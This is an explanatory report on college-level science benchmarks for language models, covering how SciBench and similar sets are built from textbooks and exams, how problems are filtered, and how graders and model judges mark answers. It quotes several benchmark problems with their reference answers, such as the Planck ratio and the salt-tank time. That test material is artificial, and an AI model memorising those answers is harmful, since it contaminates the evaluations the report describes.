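# College-level science benchmarks for large language models: what they measure and how well they separate models

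## What is a college-level science benchmark?

A college-level science benchmark is a fixed set of university problems in physics, chemistry, mathematics or engineering that researchers use to score language models. It includes a reference answer to each problem and a rule for marking. Most of the problems come from textbooks and course exams, and most have a single number as the answer. The model writes out a solution and earns the point if its final answer matches the reference, usually with no credit for the working. *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, SciBench, built from ten textbooks and the exams of a few university courses.

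A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that continues text. Its developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts the next word well across a very large body of text, and then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A language model on its own has no calculator, which matters for science problems. It produces the number at the end of a derivation the same way it produces the words before it, as a likely continuation, so the number may be wrong even when everything before it is right.

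The usual score is accuracy, the share of problems that a model gets right, so 30 correct answers to 60 problems make 50%. Evaluators use this number to answer two different questions, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguished in its February 2026 *New Report*. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. Someone who takes a score on SciBench's 58 classical mechanics problems as a sign that a model can do college mechanics is estimating generalized accuracy, which is less certain because the model might have scored differently on 58 other problems. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

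Benchmarks are a common and inexpensive way to measure models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, they may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. A set of science problems does not test how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, or how well the model performs as an agent that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. Those tests raise their own difficulties, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, excludes both from its best-practice document on automated evaluation.

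### Kinds of question, model and prompt

In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from a list of possible answers. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, and a model that knows a little can do better by ruling out implausible options. In a free-response problem, the model must produce the answer itself. Guessing then scores near zero, because a random number is almost never close to the right one. Free-response answers are harder to grade, though, because the same correct answer can be written in many ways.

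Models come in two kinds according to who can get hold of them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's LLaMA-2 or Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and run it on their own machines. A proprietary model, such as GPT-4, runs only on its developer's service: the user sends text and gets text back. Many papers, SciBench's included, call the downloadable kind "open-source", which is loose, since developers often release the parameters without the data or the code that produced them. A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model can rerun the same thing years later. A proprietary model can change behind its service, so its scores need a date. (On SciBench's project page the team dates its GPT scores to the day, 15 March 2024, and warns of slight differences from the paper.)

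A model family consists of models from one developer and one generation that differ in size or price. For example, Wang and colleagues tested two models from the LLaMA-2 family, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 70 billion (70B).

A prompt is the text a model receives, and its wording can change a score a lot. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the problem with no examples. In few-shot prompting, it first gets a few solved problems, which SciBench picked at random from the same textbook as the test problem. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its steps before the answer, so that each step can build on the previous ones. SciBench's zero-shot version of this took two passes. The first added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the problem, and the second gave the model its own explanation and asked for the answer. However, the standing instruction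 in the plain zero-shot setting already asked for a step-by-step solution, so comparing the two settings doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of chain-of-thought prompting.

With tool use, the model writes a program, a Python interpreter runs it, and the output becomes the answer. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to put the right formula into the program.

All the scores in the SciBench paper predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, these systems show particular gains in mathematics, coding and science, the subjects that college-level sets cover.

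### One problem, worked through

Wang and colleagues put a problem from a physical chemistry textbook by Peter Atkins and his co-authors at the front of their paper. It asks how the energy that a black body emits at 450 nanometres (blue light) compares with the energy it emits at 700 nanometres (red light) when its temperature is 298 kelvin. A black body is an idealised emitter whose light depends only on its temperature. The Sun and incandescent bulbs come close to one, according to a physics handout from the University of Toronto. The textbook uses the lamp as its example, although 298 kelvin is 25 °C, the temperature of a lamp that is switched off.

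To begin with, the solver has to recall a law, here Planck's law for the energy density ρ at wavelength λ and temperature T:

ρ(λ, T) = (8πhc / λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. Nothing in the question supplies this formula.

Next comes the setting up. The question wants a ratio, so the solver writes the law once for λ₁ = 450 nm and once for λ₂ = 700 nm and divides. The constants 8πhc cancel, which leaves

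ρ(λ₁, T) / ρ(λ₂, T) = (λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

Both λ and the exponential are in the denominator of Planck's law, so dividing the expression for 450 nm by the one for 700 nm puts the 700 nm terms in the numerator and the 450 nm terms in the denominator. This step is easy to get wrong.

What remains is computation. The first factor is (700/450)⁵, or about 9.1. The exponent hc/λkT is about 107.3 at 450 nm and about 69.0 at 700 nm. Next to numbers as large as e^69 the two "minus ones" make no difference, so the second factor is e raised to the difference of the exponents, about −38.3, which is roughly 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying the two factors gives the textbook's answer, 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. (With current values of the constants the result is nearer 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶. A shift of 0.01 in the exponent accounts for the difference, and SciBench's marking allows an error of 5%.)

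A physicist would see immediately that the answer has to be tiny. *Photons and Matter Waves*, by Ling, Sanny and Moebs, explains that a body's glow moves from infrared to red and then to orange as it heats up. A body at room temperature therefore emits almost no visible light, and far less blue than red. At 2,800 kelvin, about the temperature of a working filament, the same formula gives a ratio of about 0.15.

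GPT-4 got this problem wrong under two different prompts. With chain-of-thought prompting, it recalled Planck's law correctly, in an equivalent form with a different constant in front, and put the right numbers in. But it calculated the output at 450 nm as 1.23 × 10⁻¹⁶, about fifteen powers of ten larger than Wang and colleagues' corrected value of 1.67 × 10⁻³¹. This led to a ratio of 4.39, which would mean that an unlit lamp emits more strongly in blue than in red.

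The paper nevertheless gives GPT-4's final answer as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, about twice the reference answer of 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. GPT-4's actual answer was probably 4.39, which is too large by about sixteen powers of ten. SciBench stores a power of ten as part of the unit, so the reference answer to this problem is the number 2.10 with the "unit" 10⁻¹⁶, and the same unit seems to have been added to GPT-4's 4.39.

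When GPT-4 used Python for the arithmetic, it made an algebra error instead. It wrote the correct quotient of two Planck expressions but simplified it wrongly, leaving the exponential for 450 nm in the numerator. Wang and colleagues print the faulty line of code in the conference version of their paper. Python evaluated the line correctly, but the formula makes blue light brighter than red by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. The paper reports this value in units of 10⁻¹⁶, as 3.95 × 10³³.

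Recall succeeded both times, but it can also fail. Another SciBench problem is to calculate the mean speed of nitrogen molecules in air at 25 °C, and the reference answer is 475 metres per second. In a failed solution from the paper's appendix, the model used the formula for the root-mean-square speed, a different kind of average. Its arithmetic was correct, but its answer of 515 metres per second was about 8% too high, outside the 5% tolerance.

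All three solutions score zero, so accuracy does not distinguish between them. This is a limit of marking only final answers, since a model that cannot multiply needs a different remedy from one that does not know the physics. Wang and colleagues spent a good part of their paper sorting errors by cause for this reason. The Planck example is weak evidence about models, because the team chose it as an illustration and GPT-4 dates from early 2023.

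### Why researchers built these sets

By 2023 language models were doing very well on the available tests. GPT-4 had scored 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, the American exam for admission to graduate school. In the first version of their paper, in July 2023, Wang and colleagues argued that such results overstated models' scientific reasoning ability because the tests were too easy in particular ways.

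They objected partly to the level of existing sets. GSM8K, which is widely used, consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set, goes up to high-school competitions. They also wrote that even sets with difficult questions across many subjects required little mathematics beyond addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentiation. Many sets were multiple-choice, so a model could guess from the options and appear to understand the question. They also worried about questions from websites where the answer directly follows the question, since both may have been in a model's training data.

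The gap SciBench filled was narrower than this suggests. In the comparison table of the paper's final version, TheoremQA already has college-level, free-response problems with calculus, and its main shortcoming there is that it covers only mathematics. JEEBench, drawn from entrance exams for engineering colleges, has free-response problems in all three sciences, but below college level. SciBench combined college-level, free-response problems with coverage of all three sciences.

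The criticism about elementary arithmetic also fits poorly with the Planck problem, which needs no calculus. Once the formula is written down, the problem takes only division, multiplication and exponentials. Other SciBench problems do need more, such as one that asks for the length of the heart-shaped curve r = 1 + sin θ, which takes an integral. But the Planck problem was hard for GPT-4 because it had to recall a law, rearrange it and evaluate it without a mistake. "College-level" describes the knowledge a problem assumes more than the operations it requires.

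A harder test is also supposed to be better for comparing models, and Wang and colleagues made two claims about this. They could not have made either in 2023, when they ran the set on only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI. For the final version, they ran the textbook problems on seven models. Four were proprietary (Claude 2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo) and three were open-weight (Mistral-7B and two sizes of LLaMA-2).

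The SciBench paper claims that its benchmark separates proprietary models from open-weight ones, which did worse under every style of prompting. It also claims that the benchmark separates larger models from smaller ones in the same series, because accuracy rose with the number of parameters in both the LLaMA and GPT series. Meta publishes parameter counts for LLaMA-2, but OpenAI has not published them for the GPT models in the comparison, so the claim about the GPT series rests on sizes that outsiders can only guess.

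Both claims describe seven models at one moment. By November 2025, open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading proprietary ones, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so the gap that Wang and colleagues saw may have reflected the particular releases they tested. SciBench could show a gap partly because its problems were hard for the models of the time, the best of which failed more than half. A set that newer models solve almost completely can show little difference between them.

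## How are problem sets made from textbooks and exams?

Benchmark makers choose sources, select problems, convert printed pages into text, decide what form answers may take, and check the result. Their choices in these steps, made before any model is tested, largely determine whether the benchmark is hard enough to show a gap between models. Each step has a drawback, usually that it excludes a kind of problem found in real courses.

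### Choosing the sources

Wang and colleagues took SciBench's 869 problems from ten widely used textbooks, three in physics, four in chemistry and three in mathematics. Stewart's *Calculus: Early Transcendentals* supplied the most problems, 161, and Levine's *Quantum Chemistry* the fewest, 41. Textbooks are convenient because they include answers and years of students have worked through the exercises, but they are also protected by copyright. The team relies on fair use, the exception in US copyright law for limited use of protected works, and says it took only a small portion of each book. This keeps the counts per book low. In the team's results, each Levine problem changes a model's score on that book by 2.9 percentage points, which implies that the team tested models on only 34 of the 41.

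*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has models study the full text of eleven physics textbooks and then take a test. Because all eleven books are in copyright, the team releases only the exercises it extracted, for academic research, and scripts that rebuild the rest from a reader's own copies. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments that use the full text needs to get the books first.

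With the instructors' permission, Wang and colleagues added a second set of 103 questions from seven midterms and finals in data mining, machine learning and differential equations. (The counts per exam in their appendix add up to 104.) They describe this set as closed, so its questions are less likely to be in a model's training data, but outsiders cannot check it for errors. Unlike the textbook problems, which are free-response, 60% of the questions in the data mining midterm are multiple-choice or true-false.

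*Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses material that instructors had already posted on public course pages. Its benchmark, CFE-Bench, has 449 homework and exam problems, 305 in text alone and 144 with figures. Most are in physics or mathematics, and most of the rest are in engineering, economics or computer science. Six instructors approved the release of their material and verified the problems and solutions. The team argues that repeated use in class removes mistakes that newly written questions still contain. That is plausible, but the team reports no error rates for comparing the two kinds of question. Because the material was already public, the problems also lack the secrecy of a closed exam.

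A problem set drawn from ten textbooks or seven exams covers too little to show how a model would do across a whole degree. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses 5,579 questions from the exams, assignments and exercise sessions of 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. These make up between 33% and 66% of the required courses in each of nine programmes, so the team could report results by course as well as by question. They gave GPT-4 every question under eight different prompts and took the most common answer. GPT-4 scored at least 50% in every course sampled from the physics bachelor's degree, but at least 70% in only a third of them. The set still falls well short of a degree because it leaves out projects and any question that needs a picture, and 62% of its questions are multiple-choice.

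Three more sets differ in size, level or language. *UGPhysics* (2025) has 5,520 problems, taken from undergraduate exercise books in Chinese and translated into English. Its comparison with other benchmarks lists 11,040 because it counts every problem twice. *PHYSICS* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the top of the college range, with problems from the exams that physics doctoral students must pass before they start research. Its 2026 revision has 1,034 problems. SciEval (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2023) spans several sciences and is the least clearly college-level set of the group. *UGPhysics* counts 1,657 physics questions in it but assigns them no educational level.

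### Selecting problems

Wang and colleagues list five requirements for SciBench. The problems should demand college-level knowledge, come with detailed solutions, include figures, be hard to obtain as text, and call for advanced computation such as calculus. The collection as a whole fits these requirements better than the individual problems do. The percentages the team gives for each book imply that only about 138 of the 869 problems (16%) have a worked solution. This limited the error analysis, because annotators traced the sources of a model's errors only on problems with worked solutions.

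Figures are distributed just as unevenly across the books in SciBench. About 170 of the 177 problems with figures come from two books, the calculus text and an introductory physics text. Testing a text-only model therefore means dropping two thirds of the calculus problems, which takes calculus from the largest book in the set to one of the smaller ones. *UGPhysics* avoids this by excluding every problem with an image, which also removes any problem that depends on a circuit diagram or a graph.

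Some problems include a figure that isn't needed to solve them. One SciBench example asks for the volume of the solid formed by rotating the region between y = x and y = x² about the x-axis, which can be solved from the text alone. Another gives a particle's potential energy only as a plotted curve, so a model must read the graph to solve it. Gao and colleagues tried to keep only problems that require the figure. They removed problems that can be solved without it, and problems where a model answered every intermediate question correctly without seeing it.

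SciBench required its problems to be hard to obtain as text, to keep them out of training data. This protection is weak because a developer collecting training data could extract the problems with Mathpix, the commercial program that Wang and colleagues used. They have since put the problems on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, where anyone can download them as text.

*UGPhysics* excludes estimation, proof and explanation problems because they lack a definite answer. Gao and colleagues excluded yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and problems that require an experiment, and their reviewers removed problems they found too simple.

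### Converting pages to text

Language models handle formulas best in LaTeX, a typesetting language that represents expressions such as 10⁻¹⁶ in ordinary characters. Textbooks come as PDF files, which record where marks appear on a page but often not the structure of a formula. Mathpix converts page images to LaTeX. Seven people used it to prepare the problems for SciBench, each handling one or two books and about 100 problems. They saved images of the original problems and answers for later verification.

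Small misreadings at this stage can ruin a problem. If the program loses a superscript, 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 10 − 16, which is −6. The check Wang and colleagues describe for this step is that the LaTeX compiles without syntax errors, which would not catch this mistake because 10 − 16 also compiles. The *UGPhysics* team, which also used Mathpix, reviewed and corrected the converted files by hand.

Chen and colleagues automated more of the work. They converted their books with another program, MinerU, and repaired common errors such as broken superscripts and lost figure captions, first with fixed rules and then with a language model. They had to write separate extraction code for every book and competition because their layouts differ. Some books print answers beside the problem, some at the end of the chapter and some in a separate manual, so the code has to match each answer to the right question.

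### Fixing the form of the answer

For the textbook set, Wang and colleagues accept only answers that are a single number. They convert exact expressions to decimals, so √2/π becomes 0.450, and store the unit separately. A program can then grade an answer by comparing two numbers. Requiring numerical answers makes SciBench inexpensive to run, but it also limits the range of questions more than any other choice.

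SciBench prints in full a differential equations problem in which salt water flows into a tank and the mixture drains out at the same rate. The problem asks the solver to set up the equation for this process, find the amount of salt at any time, find the limiting amount, and find when the salt comes within 2% of that limit. SciBench records only the answer to the last part, (ln 50)/0.03, or about 130.4 minutes. A student would earn most of the marks for setting up and solving the equation, but SciBench gives no credit for those steps.

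Problem sets made from textbooks and exams leave out proofs and derivations, which are a large part of the work in advanced courses. When Feng and colleagues revised their doctoral exam set in 2026, they deleted 752 of its 3,482 subquestions, more than a fifth, because these asked for a proof, an explanation or a drawing. In the final version, 60% of the answers are formulas, 31% are numbers and 9% are short text. Keeping only questions answered by a single number would have removed more than two thirds of these questions.

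Other teams allow more forms of answer. Gao and colleagues describe each answer as one or more variables, each with a name, a type (numeric, formula or other), a short description and the correct value. In one of their problems, a light puck bounces back and forth between a wall and a heavy block that is sliding towards the wall, and the solver has to find the closest the block gets to the wall. The variable is x, its type is formula, and its value is L√(m/M), where L is the puck's initial distance from the wall and m and M are the masses of the puck and the block. *UGPhysics* uses seven types: number, expression, equation, interval, true-false, multiple choice, and a compound of these. These teams use a language model to mark such answers.

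For problems with several parts, Wang and colleagues either kept only the first part or made each part a separate problem. *UGPhysics* always splits them and adds the necessary information to each new problem. Both methods change how hard the problem is. For example, one problem from Feng and colleagues describes a spherical capacitor half filled with one insulating material and half with another. Part (a) asks for the electric displacement in each half, part (b) for the electric field, and part (c) for the capacitance of the whole. If part (c) becomes a separate problem and its text supplies the field from part (b), the rest is one integral and a little algebra. If the text doesn't supply the field, the solver has to recognize unprompted that the capacitance can be found from it. Keeping only part (a) leaves out the capacitance calculation.

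Leaving a problem whole also makes it harder, because it then usually counts as correct only if every part is right. Chen and colleagues scored the same answers to their olympiad problems both ways. Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 got 72% of the individual parts right in a single attempt but only 40% of the complete problems, so the scoring rule can change how hard a problem set looks.

Cutting out parts of a problem can also damage what remains. In their revision, Feng and colleagues removed 93 problems that had nothing left to grade after the cuts and another 79 that had lost a definition or context needed for the remaining parts.

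### Checking

How thoroughly a team can check its problems depends on how many it has. Gao and colleagues recruited 17 experts with at least a master's degree to judge whether each problem was too trivial, whether its target answer was well defined, and whether its solution steps were correct. The experts spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality control, or about two hours for each problem kept. At that rate, checking a set the size of *UGPhysics* would take more than 11,000 hours.

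The doctoral exam set suggests that ordinary human checking is not enough. Seven second- and third-year undergraduates wrote the solutions, the authors reviewed every one, and a second annotator checked each problem. For the revision, Feng and colleagues rechecked everything with language models. One model solved the problem without seeing the reference answer, another compared the two answers and re-derived the result where they differed, and a third reviewed the outcome with no knowledge of the earlier steps. This led to corrected reference answers for 245 of the 1,034 problems in the final release, nearly a quarter.

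The benchmark also ranks two of the models that checked its reference answers, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If a corrected answer contained a mistake that these models also make, it would count in their favour. The team limited this risk by requiring a second verifier for each correction and by keeping the original answer wherever the dispute was over interpretation or convention.

Wang and colleagues note in SciBench's repository that they have made minor changes to the dataset since its release and keep the previous version in a separate branch. Two papers that report a SciBench score may therefore have used slightly different problems.

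The table compares the sets.

| Set | Year | Problems | Subjects | Answer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench textbook set, Wang and colleagues | 2023, final version 2024 | 869 (177 with figures) | Physics, chemistry, mathematics | One number |
| SciBench exam set, Wang and colleagues | 2023, final version 2024 | 103 | Data mining, machine learning, differential equations | Free response, multiple choice, true-false |
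| SciEval | 2023 | 1,657 in physics | Several sciences | Mixed; three types in physics |
| EPFL courses, Borges and colleagues | 2024 | 5,579 | 50 science and engineering courses | 62% multiple choice, 38% open |
| *UGPhysics* | 2025 | 5,520, each in Chinese and English | Physics, 13 subjects | Seven types |
| PHYSICS, Feng and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | 1,034 (248 with figures) | Physics, six fields | Formulas, numbers, short text |
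| CFE-Bench, Gao and colleagues | 2026 | 449 (144 with figures) | More than 20 science and engineering subjects | Typed variables |
| StudyBench, Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 178 | Physics and astronomy | Nine types |

### Keeping only what a model gets wrong

Recent models solve most textbook exercises, so a problem set sampled evenly from a textbook soon becomes too easy. One remedy is to run a chosen model on every candidate problem and keep only the ones it gets wrong.

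To filter problems for StudyBench, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, eight attempts at each one. A problem counted as failed if no attempt got every part right. The team drew a sample of the failed textbook exercises, balanced across subfields, and added 15 that the model had solved in exactly one attempt so that the easier subfields would not be empty. This produced 88 textbook problems, and the other 90 problems come from six international physics and astronomy olympiads.

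The filter makes the problems hard for Qwen3-8B, but it also makes that model's score meaningless. Qwen3-8B solves 0% of the complete olympiad problems because the team removed every one it could solve. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from Meta, also scores 0%. On individual parts of the same problems, with eight attempts each, Qwen3-8B gets 56% right and Llama 15%, so the score on complete problems hides a large difference in physics ability. A leaderboard that includes the filter model will understate its ability relative to every competitor, and probably that of closely related models too, since models with similar training tend to miss similar problems.

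Chance also distorts filtered problem sets. A model that solves a certain problem one time in twenty will still fail all of eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. A filter that keeps problems the model failed eight times therefore keeps many that it can occasionally solve, and the model would solve some of them in a new set of attempts without having improved. Chen and colleagues trained or prompted Qwen3-8B with seven methods of self-improvement, which raised its score on complete olympiad problems from 0% to between 2.6% and 7.0%. Some of that small gain could be due to chance.

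Keeping only the problems a model fails also collects faulty problems. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the problem as hard. Even rare errors can become a large share of the filtered set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate problems have a wrong reference answer, and the model solves 80% of the sound ones. It is marked wrong on 190 sound problems and all 50 faulty ones, so about 21% of the 240 problems in the filtered set are faulty, up from 5% of the candidates.

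After testing their models, Feng and colleagues looked for remaining errors by reviewing the problems that all five leading models had missed. They removed 75 with confirmed defects, including 27 with wrong reference answers and 27 with an ambiguous question or answer. If they had instead treated the problems that all five models missed as the hardest ones, they would have kept all 75.

Chen and colleagues screened for unsolvable problems only in the olympiad half of their set. For each of these problems, a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, used textbook passages to write hints that didn't state the answer. The team kept a problem only if Qwen3-8B, given these hints, reached the reference answer at least once in eight attempts. This should remove many faulty problems, but DeepSeek V4 Pro saw the reference solution while writing the hints, so it could have steered Qwen3-8B towards a wrong reference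 answer. When GLM-5.1 wrote hints independently, Qwen3-8B solved 56 of the 90 problems.

The textbook half had no such test. The team argues that the material needed to solve each exercise is in the same chapter, which is true but doesn't show that the recorded answer is correct. Of those 88 problems, 73 were included because Qwen3-8B failed them all eight times, but it would also be marked wrong all eight times if a script had copied the answer from the wrong line of the answer key.

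## How is an answer marked right or wrong?

Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark can mark a model's answer incorrectly. The grader, the program or model that does the marking, has to find the final answer in a long solution and decide whether it matches the reference. Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive.

The method used to find the answer in a model's response can change its score. SciBench's team instructed models to put their answers in a box, using a LaTeX command that a program can search for, and checked by hand for answers the program had missed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that the extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Most of the graders in those studies supply rewards for training reasoning models, but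 they do the same job as a benchmark's grader.

### Numbers within a tolerance

SciBench accepts a numerical answer if it is within 5% of the reference answer. If the reference is 2.10, answers from 1.995 to 2.205 are marked right. The margin allows for rounding and for slightly different values of constants.

The same 5% tolerance is strict for some problems and lax for others, because some answers depend much more steeply on their inputs. In the Planck problem, the ratio of blue to red light is proportional to e^(−11,419/T), where T is the temperature in kelvin. Rounding the stated 298 K to 300 K changes the exponent from −38.32 to −38.06, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.29 and gives 2.68 × 10⁻¹⁶, 28% above the reference. A solver who rounds this way fails even with the right law, algebra and arithmetic. The temperature has to be correct to within about 0.4 K for the answer to pass.

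In other problems, the 5% tolerance is wide enough to accept an answer that leaves out part of the physics. In another SciBench problem, the solver must find the pressure of 92.4 kg of nitrogen in a one-cubic-metre vessel at 500 K. The instructions are to use the van der Waals equation, which corrects the ideal gas law for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The reference answer is 140 atmospheres. The ideal gas law gives about 135 atmospheres, which is only about 3% too low, so a solver who ignores the instructions and uses it is still marked right.

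Relative tolerances also work badly for whole-number answers. If the correct count is 40, an answer of 41 is 2.5% off and passes. Gupta and Joshi describe a narrower version of this fault in a mathematics grader that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

Because SciBench stores the power of ten with the unit, the grader compares only the 2.10 in the Planck answer. Wang and colleagues did this to avoid overflow (numbers too extreme for a program to handle). It also fits their instruction to give answers to three decimal places, which would turn the full value into 0.000. But a model that calculated 2.10 × 10⁻¹³ and put 2.10 in the box would pass, although its result is a thousand times too large, and a model that put the full, correct value in the box could fail.

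*SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis on tables, still applies the 5% margin to plain numerical answers. It uses a language model to grade only the answers that a program can't check.

### Comparing formulas

Two formulas can look different and still be equal, so comparing their text is not enough. A symbolic grader uses a computer algebra program, often the Python library SymPy, to convert the model's answer and the reference answer from LaTeX into mathematical expressions, subtract one from the other and simplify the difference. If the result is zero, the grader marks the answer correct.

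No program can simplify every expression fully, so the difference between two equal answers may not reduce to zero. For this reason, *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) treats a failed comparison as undecided and has three language models vote on the answer.

*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a grading method that also gives partial credit. Its 500 physics problems range from high school to olympiad level, and each answer is a single formula. The grader takes the boxed formula, cleans up the LaTeX, converts it to a SymPy expression and simplifies it. It assumes that every symbol is positive. This makes simplification easier, but the grader then treats q and |q| as equal, which is wrong if q is a negative charge. SymPy then tests whether the answer equals the reference, both by algebra and by substituting numbers,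 and an equal answer scores 100.

If the two are not equal, the grader represents each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers and symbols at the ends. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the reference tree into the model's tree. The relative edit distance r is this count divided by the size of the reference tree, and the score is 60 − 100r, or zero once r exceeds 0.6. For example, the reference might be 2L sin ωt and the answer 2L sin 2ωt. If the reference tree has seven nodes (two multiplications, the sine, and 2, L, ω and t), the extra 2 is one insertion, so r = 1/7 and the answer scores about 46.

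Leaving out or adding a whole term counts as fewer edits than changing its parts one by one. For example, deleting a ten-node term counts as 8 edits instead of 10. In physics, a missing term often corresponds to a single overlooked effect, such as the dipole part of an electric potential.

The score measures how similar two formulas look, not how good the physics is. Every node counts equally, so an answer with impossible units can score as well as one with a wrong factor of 2. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a condensed matter physics benchmark, extends the method to equations, intervals, matrices and inequalities.

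PHYBench's grader also gives zero if anything goes wrong while it reads or converts the formula, and this rule can punish correct answers. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found an example when they had physicists review rejected answers. Three identical balls touch on a smooth table with a rope around them, and a fourth rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the problem asks for the tension in the rope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference was (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

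P/(3√6) = (P × √6) / (3 × √6 × √6) = √6 P/18

so the two are the same, about 0.136P. The grader gave the answer zero.

SymPy handles this identity easily, so the fault probably lay in reading or converting the answer, although Ansari and colleagues do not give the cause. They found such rejections mainly among rule-based graders (programs that follow fixed rules). In another case, from the benchmark PRISM-Physics, a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water scored zero, although it differed from the reference only in details such as writing e^(−bx/m) for e^(−(b/m)x) and "x(t) =" for "x =".

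### Matching options

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program searches the response for the chosen letter (A to D or A to J, depending on the benchmark) and compares it with the answer key. If the program finds no letter, the response counts as wrong.

When only the letter is graded, a model gets no credit for giving the content of the correct option without naming its letter, but gets credit for picking the right letter for a bad reason.

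### A language model as judge

Evaluators often give a language model the question, the reference answer and the response, and ask it whether the response is correct. The model can recognise that "half a metre" and "50 cm" are the same answer without a rule written for that case. How much of the response the grading model receives also matters.

Gao and colleagues tested this for CFE-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, answered the 305 text problems, and experts labelled each response correct or incorrect. A smaller OpenAI model then judged the same responses in three ways. One was to compare the whole response with the instructor's whole solution, and another was to compare it with just the correct values of the answer variables.

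In the third set-up, the judge first extracts the value of each answer variable from the response, using the variable's name, type and description but not its correct value. It then compares the extracted values with the reference values, and the response passes only if all of them match. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| What the judge compared | Agreement with experts | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted |
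|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with reference values | 98.0% | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| Whole response with reference values | 96.7% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Whole response with whole solution | 89.7% | 11 | 20.5 |

Comparing whole solutions let through about sixteen times as many wrong answers as comparing extracted values. Gao and colleagues suggest three reasons. Many correct steps can make a response look right even when its final value is wrong. A judge comparing two long texts may match them on overlapping content, or treat the reference's answer as the model's. A fluent, coherent explanation also makes a judge more likely to accept a result despite a small algebraic slip.

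In the CFE-Bench problem of the puck bouncing between a wall and a heavy block, the closest the block gets to the wall is L√(m/M). A response could apply conservation of energy and momentum correctly through a page of collisions and still end with L√(M/m). It would share nearly all its content with the instructor's solution, but its answer would be impossible, because it puts the block's closest approach farther from the wall than the puck's starting point, which the block has already reached. Comparing only the two final formulas makes the inverted fraction easy to spot.

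Extraction rejected about three times as many correct responses as comparing the whole response with the reference values did. The prompts may be one cause. The extraction prompt removes units from numbers, but under the comparison prompt, the judge should accept 100 cm for 1 m. A correct answer in centimetres could therefore be compared as 100, without its unit, against a reference of 1.

The experiment used one answering model and one judge, and judges can behave differently on other text. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), leading models marked complete solutions to high-school exam problems, including the steps. The models failed on 12.8% of solutions written by language models and 28.7% of those written by students. *Rethinking LLM Judges* reports that judges' marks for mathematics can change with the wording of the prompt, and that letting a judge reason freely before marking often makes it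 less consistent.

### How often graders get it wrong

Rule-based graders rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three widely used graders on answers from an open-weight reasoning model, and more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On a difficult problem set, however, they recognised as few as 78% of the correct answers. They missed a larger share as the models became stronger and the problems more varied, because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have complicated answers.

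A symbolic grader's accuracy depends on the form of the answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic grader with a small model judge on 400 responses. The symbolic grader accepted no wrong answers, but it wrongly rejected about 8.7% of responses, mostly those whose answers had several parts or unusual forms. The rate was only 0.7% on problems from a competition where every answer is a whole number. The model judge tended to make the opposite error, giving credit for unfinished work.

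Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The graders should do better on single-number answers like SciBench's than on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) found that words in the answer were the most common reason correct answers were rejected, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

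Small choices in setting up a grader can matter as much as the method. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewritings of reference answers. Two of those configurations came from the same software library but gave different verdicts on about half of the rewritings. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the library its team used could alter a reference answer while reading it unless they first put the answer in a LaTeX box.

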